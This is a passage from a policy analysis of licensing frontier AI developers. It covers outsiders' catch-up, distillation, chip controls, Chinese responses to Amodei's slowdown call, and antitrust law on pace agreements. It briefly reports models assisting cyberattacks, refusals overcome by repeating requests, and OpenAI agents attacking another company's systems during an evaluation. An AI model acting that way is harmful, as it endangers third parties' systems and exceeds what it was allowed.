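If licensees with a lead of *L* months slow to a fraction *s* of their former speed, and outsiders slow to a fraction *v* of that same speed, the outsiders catch up after *L* / (*v* − *s*) months, or never if *v* is no greater than *s*. Suppose half of the outsiders' progress comes from copying the licensees, and that half slows as much as the licensees do. When the licensees drop to half speed, the outsiders drop to three-quarters speed, and a four-month lead lasts 16 months instead of the eight it would last if the outsiders didn't slow.

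### How much do outsiders copy?

Developers can copy a rival's model by training their own on a large number of its answers, a method often called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that a developer could transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

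People disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Interconnects argued that copying could explain at most a small part of the performance of a model as strong as K3. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

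Followers also copy methods, and much of the help they get comes from knowing that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little was public about it. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months.

If the licensees slowed down, followers could still learn from every method and model released so far, and would run out of things to copy only as they caught up. Epoch AI says that copying mainly helps a developer catch up, and that it has a chance of overtaking a rival with far more computing power only if it finds better methods of its own. So a slower frontier might attract many followers who catch up and then struggle to go further. That would be enough to ruin an agreement on prices, but less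 of a threat to an agreement on the pace of development.

Licensees could make copying harder by selling their newest models only to trusted customers. They would have to agree to do this together, because a follower can learn from whichever comparable model is easiest to access. As Just Security notes, American antitrust law might treat such an agreement as an illegal limit on output.

### Chips, money, talent and law

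Access to chips is probably the strongest barrier to outsiders for now. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and China is behind in making its own chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years but is much less sure after that. Chinese companies can already smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. An agreement meant to last almost six years would therefore outlast the period in which anyone can confidently expect this barrier to hold.

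Goldstein and Salib argue that money is a weaker barrier. Their case against calling AI a natural monopoly rests largely on fast followers, companies that quickly catch up with the leaders. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and DeepSeek later trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

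Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, if the licensees didn't improve their models for two years, entrants could match a model that cost $1 billion to train for $125 million. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway whose rivals see the cost of laying the same track halve every eight months. They also doubt that having the most users protects a leader, because developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems in virtual environments.

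They conclude that no developer will be able to charge monopoly prices for long. If they are right, licensees could keep earning large rents only if the licence itself kept competitors out. But their argument is about models that are nearly as good as the best. Small improvements at the frontier take a lot of extra computing power, so staying slightly behind costs much less than leading.

This also explains where the leaders' profits come from. Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. If licensees stopped making new tasks possible, others would soon offer the same capabilities for much less.

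The leading developers currently have an advantage in hiring talent. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. But a strict limit on capability research would leave many of the licensees' researchers with little to do, and some might take their knowledge to an outsider.

The licence is a strong barrier inside the countries that recognise it, because their governments can refuse an unlicensed developer access to large data centres and forbid banks and hospitals to use its models. A start-up in one of those countries has to obey, but a foreign developer can carry on, and once it has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A licence therefore works best against the outsiders that would have been easiest to supervise. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on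 capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that even the White House's voluntary reviews of some closed models did not cover open ones.

### If outsiders draw level

The licensees could keep to their agreement and let outsiders take the lead. The most capable models would then come from developers that had accepted none of the rules. Some evidence suggests that such models would be easier to misuse. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without objecting when AISI and CAISI tested it. AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove many of its safeguards.

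Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for only roughly $1,000 per release. These findings concern misuse, however, and provide little evidence about whether an outsider would be more likely than a licensee to lose control of its own model.

The licensees would more likely speed up before they lost the lead, because having rents to protect would give them a strong motive to pre-empt rivals. Their governments might insist that they speed up. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Amodei, who had made the best-known of those calls, told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

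The size of the licensees' lead limits how much they can slow down. Suppose they are four months ahead and want to stay at least one month ahead, while outsiders continue at full speed. They can delay their own progress by three months in total, whether by pausing for three months, working at half speed for six, or working at three-quarters speed for twelve. After that, they have to return to full speed. Gan's common rule requires 51 months of delay, and even his looser rule requires 12.

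According to Gan's formulas, lengthening the takeoff period by even three months, from 18 to 21, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to a little under 70%. This estimate leaves out any danger from the outsiders' own models.

Slowing the outsiders lets the licensees delay longer with the same lead. If the outsiders develop at three-quarters speed, the licensees can work at half speed for 12 months before their lead falls to one month. This delays their development by six months, instead of the three possible if the outsiders work at full speed.

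A cartel that has set its price too high can cut it overnight, but if licensees slow down and outsiders gain on them, the lost lead is harder to recover. Returning to full speed would only stop the gap from shrinking. To widen it again, licensees would have to develop faster than the outsiders, which would mean racing harder than they did before the agreement.

### What if everyone published everything?

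The threat from outsiders changes if nobody can get ahead. In Gan's model, if all developers published their capability findings at once, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without having to agree on it.

This seems to contradict the worry about open-weight models. But as Gan acknowledges, real releases fall short of complete and immediate publication.

Even a short delay in publishing restores part of the contest. With his value for how much arriving early matters, a four-month head start over two otherwise equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 40%.

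Open-weight releases also leave some research private, because others can run the model without learning everything about how its developer made it. Developers may change their minds about openness. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, and that Meta has wavered since its chief executive called open source "the path forward" in 2024.

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals. If the licensees published all their findings, outsiders who published nothing could add secret work of their own to those findings and would then have the only private lead in the industry.

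Gan also assumes the catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, so his result excludes the danger of giving strangers the means to attack a power grid or make a weapon. Immediate publication might slow the developers but increase that danger.

### Whom would the licence have to include?

As a rule of thumb, licensees can delay the frontier by 12 months without losing the lead only if every developer less than 12 months behind joins them or slows down for some other reason. By all the measurements above, that includes the leading Chinese developers. For the common rule's 51-month delay, it includes every developer that can already match the best models of mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released.

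In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for leading developers to slow down. As Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or using foreign data centres remotely.

China's foreign ministry responded by accusing Amodei of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). An editorial in *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also accused him of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by NDTV. Four days later, Global Times'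 *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) alleged that the American executives' real motive was to keep dominating the market.

*China Daily*, another state newspaper, compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing its guest list. It added that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global", as quoted in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Tom's Hardware).

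Chinese state media have an obvious interest in discrediting export controls, and their charge about motives is no easier to prove than the similar one American critics make. But in The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang points out that Amodei wants to widen the American lead over China even though he accepts that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. This is a real difficulty, because the chip controls that give the licensees time also give China a reason to refuse to join and to build its own chips sooner.

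Agreement may still be possible. Chinese regulators have said that AI might develop beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware, and *China Daily* itself supported cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone. A bargain could offer Chinese developers chips and a licence if they accepted the same inspections and limit on pace. The United States would give up part of its lead, so it would have to trust the inspections more than the export controls.

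Until such a bargain existed, the licensing countries would have to control what outsiders need most:

- large quantities of advanced chips, including chips that outsiders rent remotely
- the licensees' strongest models, whose weights and outputs outsiders could steal or copy
- the licensees' unpublished research methods
- sales of unlicensed models to businesses in the member countries.

These controls only have to keep outsiders from developing faster than the licensees. Under the common rule, though, the licensees would be nearly at a standstill, so the controls would have to stop outsiders almost entirely.

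Low prices would help too. In the first example, the outsider stayed out when the licensees charged 40 but entered when they charged 80. So licensees who want their restraint on pace to last should avoid agreeing on prices, even if the law allows it.

Licensing would also have to be open to new developers that meet the safety standards and accept the limit on pace. In Gan's main scenario, admitting them does no harm as long as the common rule binds everyone, because the rule sets the same pace however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own danger, there is a case for capping their number. Existing licensees would gain from a cap even if it made no one safer, so the licensing authority would have to decide on admissions without giving them a veto.

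## Can the law allow an agreement on pace and forbid one on price?

American courts treat an agreement among rivals to sell less almost as harshly as an agreement to charge more, because restricting supply usually raises prices. An agreement to develop AI more slowly also restricts supply, since customers get new models later. The question of whether the law could permit slower development without permitting higher prices was mostly theoretical until 2026, when the leading developers began to discuss publicly how they might slow down together.

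### From an essay to a lawsuit

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead reported. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of the leading developers, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 12 September Amodei published a three-step plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

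The first step is to embed independent evaluators in each company, from organisations such as METR, which tests AI systems. According to Holland & Knight, they would check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents as they happen and assess how its models behave. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. A developer can admit evaluators without asking its rivals, and Anthropic promised to do so whatever the others did.

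In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common limits. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer continued developing it. The limits might also cover the computing power used for training and the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would bring in non-democratic countries, with international inspections.

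The second step is a pace agreement, which Amodei acknowledged might be illegal. Fortune reported that he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, "or at least enable" them with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would not obviously cover a promise to train with less computing power. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

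Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

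On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They want triple damages for subscribers across the country and an order barring the companies from jointly limiting the pace of development, computing power, training or release dates. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) explains that each company could still take its own safety measures. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies lobbying for regulation, or even for an exemption.

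The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. According to Stan, the complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. If a court accepted this argument, a company that openly asked for permission would be worse off than one that kept quiet.

The plaintiffs may find it hard to show that there was an agreement. The chief executives endorsed an essay, but none of their endorsements seems to have set a limit, a date or a penalty. Lehane's remark is better evidence of contact, though rivals can work together on safety tests without agreeing on speed. The claim for damages also looks weak so far, because it covers only subscriptions bought on or after 12 September, six days before the plaintiffs sued. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

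The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Because it sets no limit on speed, it carries much less antitrust risk than Amodei's second step and would do much less to slow the race.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every agreement "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, so the Supreme Court reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Because Section 1 applies only to agreements, a developer that slows down on its own does not violate it, even if it hopes that others will follow.

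Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to restrict output are usually illegal per se too. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Courts may not automatically condemn a limit on output if it is ancillary, meaning subordinate to a lawful joint project and reasonably necessary to it. Suppose two developers build a shared test for dangerous behaviour and agree not to release a model until they have run the test on it. The delay helps make the test useful, so a court might well weigh its benefits. If they instead agree to wait six months without any joint project, the delay is the whole agreement, which lawyers call a naked restraint.

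Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress, so it did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous.

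The engineers' ban dealt with price and was only indirectly connected to safety. A limit on training a dangerous model is more directly about safety, but the Court's reasoning does not depend on how strong the connection is. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city paid them more. Better pay might have improved representation, but the Court still held the boycott illegal per se.

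The law is much more lenient towards joint lobbying. Licensees who agreed not to deal with anyone who uses open-weight models could face an antitrust suit, but they would generally be protected if they jointly persuaded Congress to ban those models, even though a ban would shut out competitors more completely. Antitrust law is therefore a weak defence against licensees who want to use the licensing system to keep others out.

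European law leaves more room for a pace agreement. Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty names limits on "technical development" among the agreements it bans. But Article 101(3) permits an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no unnecessary restrictions.
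- It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

In 1999 the European Commission let makers of washing machines agree to stop making or importing their least efficient models. It counted lower pollution from power stations and lower electricity bills for customers as benefits, and the companies continued to compete on price. AI developers would find an agreement on pace harder to justify, because it would delay new technology instead of promoting it and, if it included every frontier developer, might leave too little competition.

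### Two readings of the same agreement

The subscribers in *Buist* see a pace agreement as a limit on output. They pay for a service that keeps improving, and would get less improvement for the same money. They accept that AI may need to slow down for safety, but object to companies arranging the slowdown themselves. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

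Suppose developers agree to a six-month delay. Subscribers lose improvements worth 3 but gain reliability worth 1, and everyone is spared an expected loss of 100 from a catastrophe. The agreement does more harm than good if a court counts only the effects on the service subscribers buy, but it is clearly worthwhile if the court also counts the catastrophe.

Defenders of a pace agreement can argue that it also protects the market, because a catastrophe would harm subscribers and might leave no market to compete in. In the example, subscribers benefit overall if more than 2 of the 100 would have fallen on them. But that benefit still comes from developers competing less, and the Court refused to hear that kind of argument from the engineers. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought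 anything. He also thinks a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against taking that chance.

The legal risk depends on how developers design the agreement. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger. The antitrust risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a court may treat a formal agreement as illegal per se.

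In a version between these two, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which decides when they must pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A court might also infer an agreement among the developers if each signed only because it knew the others would.

The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but it would probably collapse sooner.

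### What the Senate bill would exempt

The case for changing the law is strongest where companies want to do something the government would welcome. Just Security gives the example of a voluntary 30-day government review before a new model's release. Several developers might allow 90 days if their competitors did too, but they fear that agreeing to do so would be illegal.

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would let companies share information and assistance to deal with certain security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI to reduce those risks.

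The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- substantial help in making biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

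Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, stating the risk and what they planned to restrict. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, though the bill allows other purposes to account for an insubstantial part of what they did. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if their agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

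These conditions would rule out some of what happened in September, because companies that began a joint slowdown before notifying the department would not be exempt. But the department would not have to approve anything, and the bill sets no waiting period between notice and delay, no expiry date for the agreement, and no requirement to let other developers join.

The bill also has a gap on price. Its permission to share information expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price and cost information, but its permission for joint delays has no similar exclusion. Open price-fixing would still be hard to describe as delaying or limiting AI for safety. But a court might conclude that Congress left the exclusion out deliberately, and companies could exploit this by agreeing on how much service to sell.

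Testing is another weak point. Letting developers agree to limit it makes some sense, because evaluations can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. But the wording that allows such an agreement could also protect an agreement to do less safety testing, if the companies convinced a court that they meant to reduce risk.

An article in Just Security, written by supporters of the bill who advised its sponsors, argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The burden of proof would probably deter an obvious price cartel, but it would be less effective against developers that sincerely worried about safety and also expected to profit from a slowdown. A judge who read "exclusive purpose" strictly could deny them the exemption over one email about profit margins, while a loose reading could let almost any licensee qualify.

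### Guidance, safe harbours and orders

Congress has loosened antitrust law for joint research before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses rather than triple that amount. But it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests extending the act to restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. Only specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would trigger the exception. The exception would be narrower than the Senate bill, which has no expiry date.

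The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, could also explain what they consider legal. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened a public inquiry into replacing them in 2026. Several market-oriented groups, including the Mercatus Center and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked for guidance on AI security.

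Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress turned this into a legal exemption 20 months later. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement concerned technical information about threats. The statement does not settle whether rivals can agree on the pace of development or on release dates.

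| Legal route | Could it cover a joint delay? | Would it protect developers from private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines from the two agencies | Perhaps, if they addressed it | No |
| A Justice Department review of one proposal | Perhaps, but reviews often take months | No |
| The existing law on joint research | No | Only for the research it covers |
| The joint research law with Felstead's change | Yes, after specific events and for a limited time | Partly, by limiting damages |
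| The Senate bill | Yes, after notice | Yes, if developers could prove their purpose |
| A law or licence that orders the delay | Yes, without an agreement | Largely |

The option in the last row is the simplest way to separate pace from price. Felstead points out that if a law required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, they would be obeying it, not conspiring. A licensing authority could impose the same pace on every licensee and keep the ban on price-fixing. Amodei's 30 November proposal, which would let a government block a model's training, is closer to this approach than his request for a waiver was.

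An order has drawbacks too. Officials would have to choose a pace and revise it as safety research progressed, and the developers would still know more than the officials. Ordinary antitrust law would also apply to any agreement among licensees to go slower than the order required.

### Objections to an exemption

The government's competition officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq quoted Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." A moat is a barrier that protects an established company from competitors. Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, have little else in common with the Trump administration, but they also think existing law is enough. Kanter said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because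 the law doesn't forbid it.

That reassures developers who want to share test results, but it leaves open whether a joint slowdown counts as legitimate. Stanley Woodward, who was then running the antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Subscribers could still sue, regardless of any meeting or official's opinion.

On 7 October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a set of answers from antitrust experts with a range of political views. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One worried that companies have often used safety as a pretext for standards that keep competitors out. Another argued that weighing safety against competition is beyond the agencies'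 expertise, and that allowing it once would invite the same argument for other social goals.

These critics want to keep antitrust law as it is, but some would accept a binding limit set by a government. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance, because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to regulation either.

Congress may not act soon. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what they will do about AI. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

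### Which conditions would keep prices out?

The most important condition is what the agreement may limit. In the earlier example of Arrow's argument, competitors charged 60 and sold 40 units. If they agreed to sell only 20 because heavy use was dangerous, the price would rise to 80, the same as the monopolist's, even if they never mentioned price. A limit on deployment or use can therefore have the same effect as a price agreement, even if its safety purpose is real.

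A limit on capability research, by contrast, should lower the prices of existing models or leave them unchanged. If profit margins rose soon after the limit began, the authority would have a reason to investigate, although a chip shortage or a surge in demand could also raise margins. An exemption that covered only research and training would be easier to keep separate from price than the one in the Senate bill, which also covers deployment and use.

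An agreement on release dates can also raise profits without slowing development. Suppose three developers each release one model a year, and a developer earns 10 a month while its model is clearly the best, 3 while a rival's is, and 4 when all three are equal. If they all released in January, each would earn 48 a year. If they agreed to take turns, four months apart, each would earn 64, a third more, while still releasing one model a year. Developers should therefore be free to release a model at any time after it meets the common safety conditions.

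A law can easily require an agreement to serve a single purpose, but the requirement is hard to enforce because the same delay can both reduce danger and raise profits. Inspectors can check what developers restrict much more easily than why they restrict it. A list of permitted restrictions would therefore be more useful than a test of motive, and it would give honest companies more certainty about what is allowed.

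Government supervision works only if the supervisor makes decisions. American law already has a standard for this when a state lets companies restrict competition. Practising dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, which told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board, holding that it could be immune from antitrust law only if the state reviewed the substance of its decisions and could veto or change them. The Senate bill would not meet that standard, because the Justice Department would receive a notice but would not have to decide anything.

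The department might also be poorly placed to judge an AI risk. The head of its antitrust division left in February, and President Trump did not nominate a successor until July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A licensing authority with its own technical staff would be better able to review a proposed delay, while the department watched for price-fixing.

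The public would have trouble checking the supervisor, because the bill keeps the notices secret. Some details should stay secret, since a description of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. But the authority could publish who joined an agreement, what they limited and for how long, so that customers and outsiders would know what to question.

**Open membership** stops a few companies from using an agreement to exclude the rest. Several developers already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, but its members don't include SpaceXAI or any start-ups. An authority can easily require that any developer may join on the same terms, but it will find it harder to tell whether those terms favor the largest members.

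Open membership can also be abused. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep competing plastic pipes out of an influential American fire-safety code. The association that wrote the code let anyone join, so the steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to attend its annual meeting and vote against the plastic pipes. They won narrowly, and a jury later found that they had violated antitrust law. Developers could pack a safety body in the same way if each member had a vote, so the authority should make the final decision.

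**An expiry date** is the easiest condition to enforce, but it can weaken a beneficial agreement. Gan's common rule takes 69 months. If permission lasted a year at a time, the developers would need five renewals. With an 80% chance of each renewal, the agreement would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting long enough. A fixed final date also encourages cheating near the end, when the others have little time left to respond. The authority would do better to review the agreement every year and renew it unless the danger had fallen or prices had risen suspiciously.

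**A ban on exchanging prices** should also cover costs, customers and sales plans, and apply to every part of an exemption. The ban is hard to enforce when the same executives meet regularly to discuss pace. Embedded evaluators could make most of those meetings unnecessary by inspecting each developer separately and telling the others only whether it had stayed within the limit.

The ban would not guarantee competitive prices, though. AI developers publish many of their prices, so a few licensees could keep them high by watching one another, which would not violate Section 1 without an agreement. If outsiders could not enter the market and undercut the licensees, the authority might have to regulate prices.
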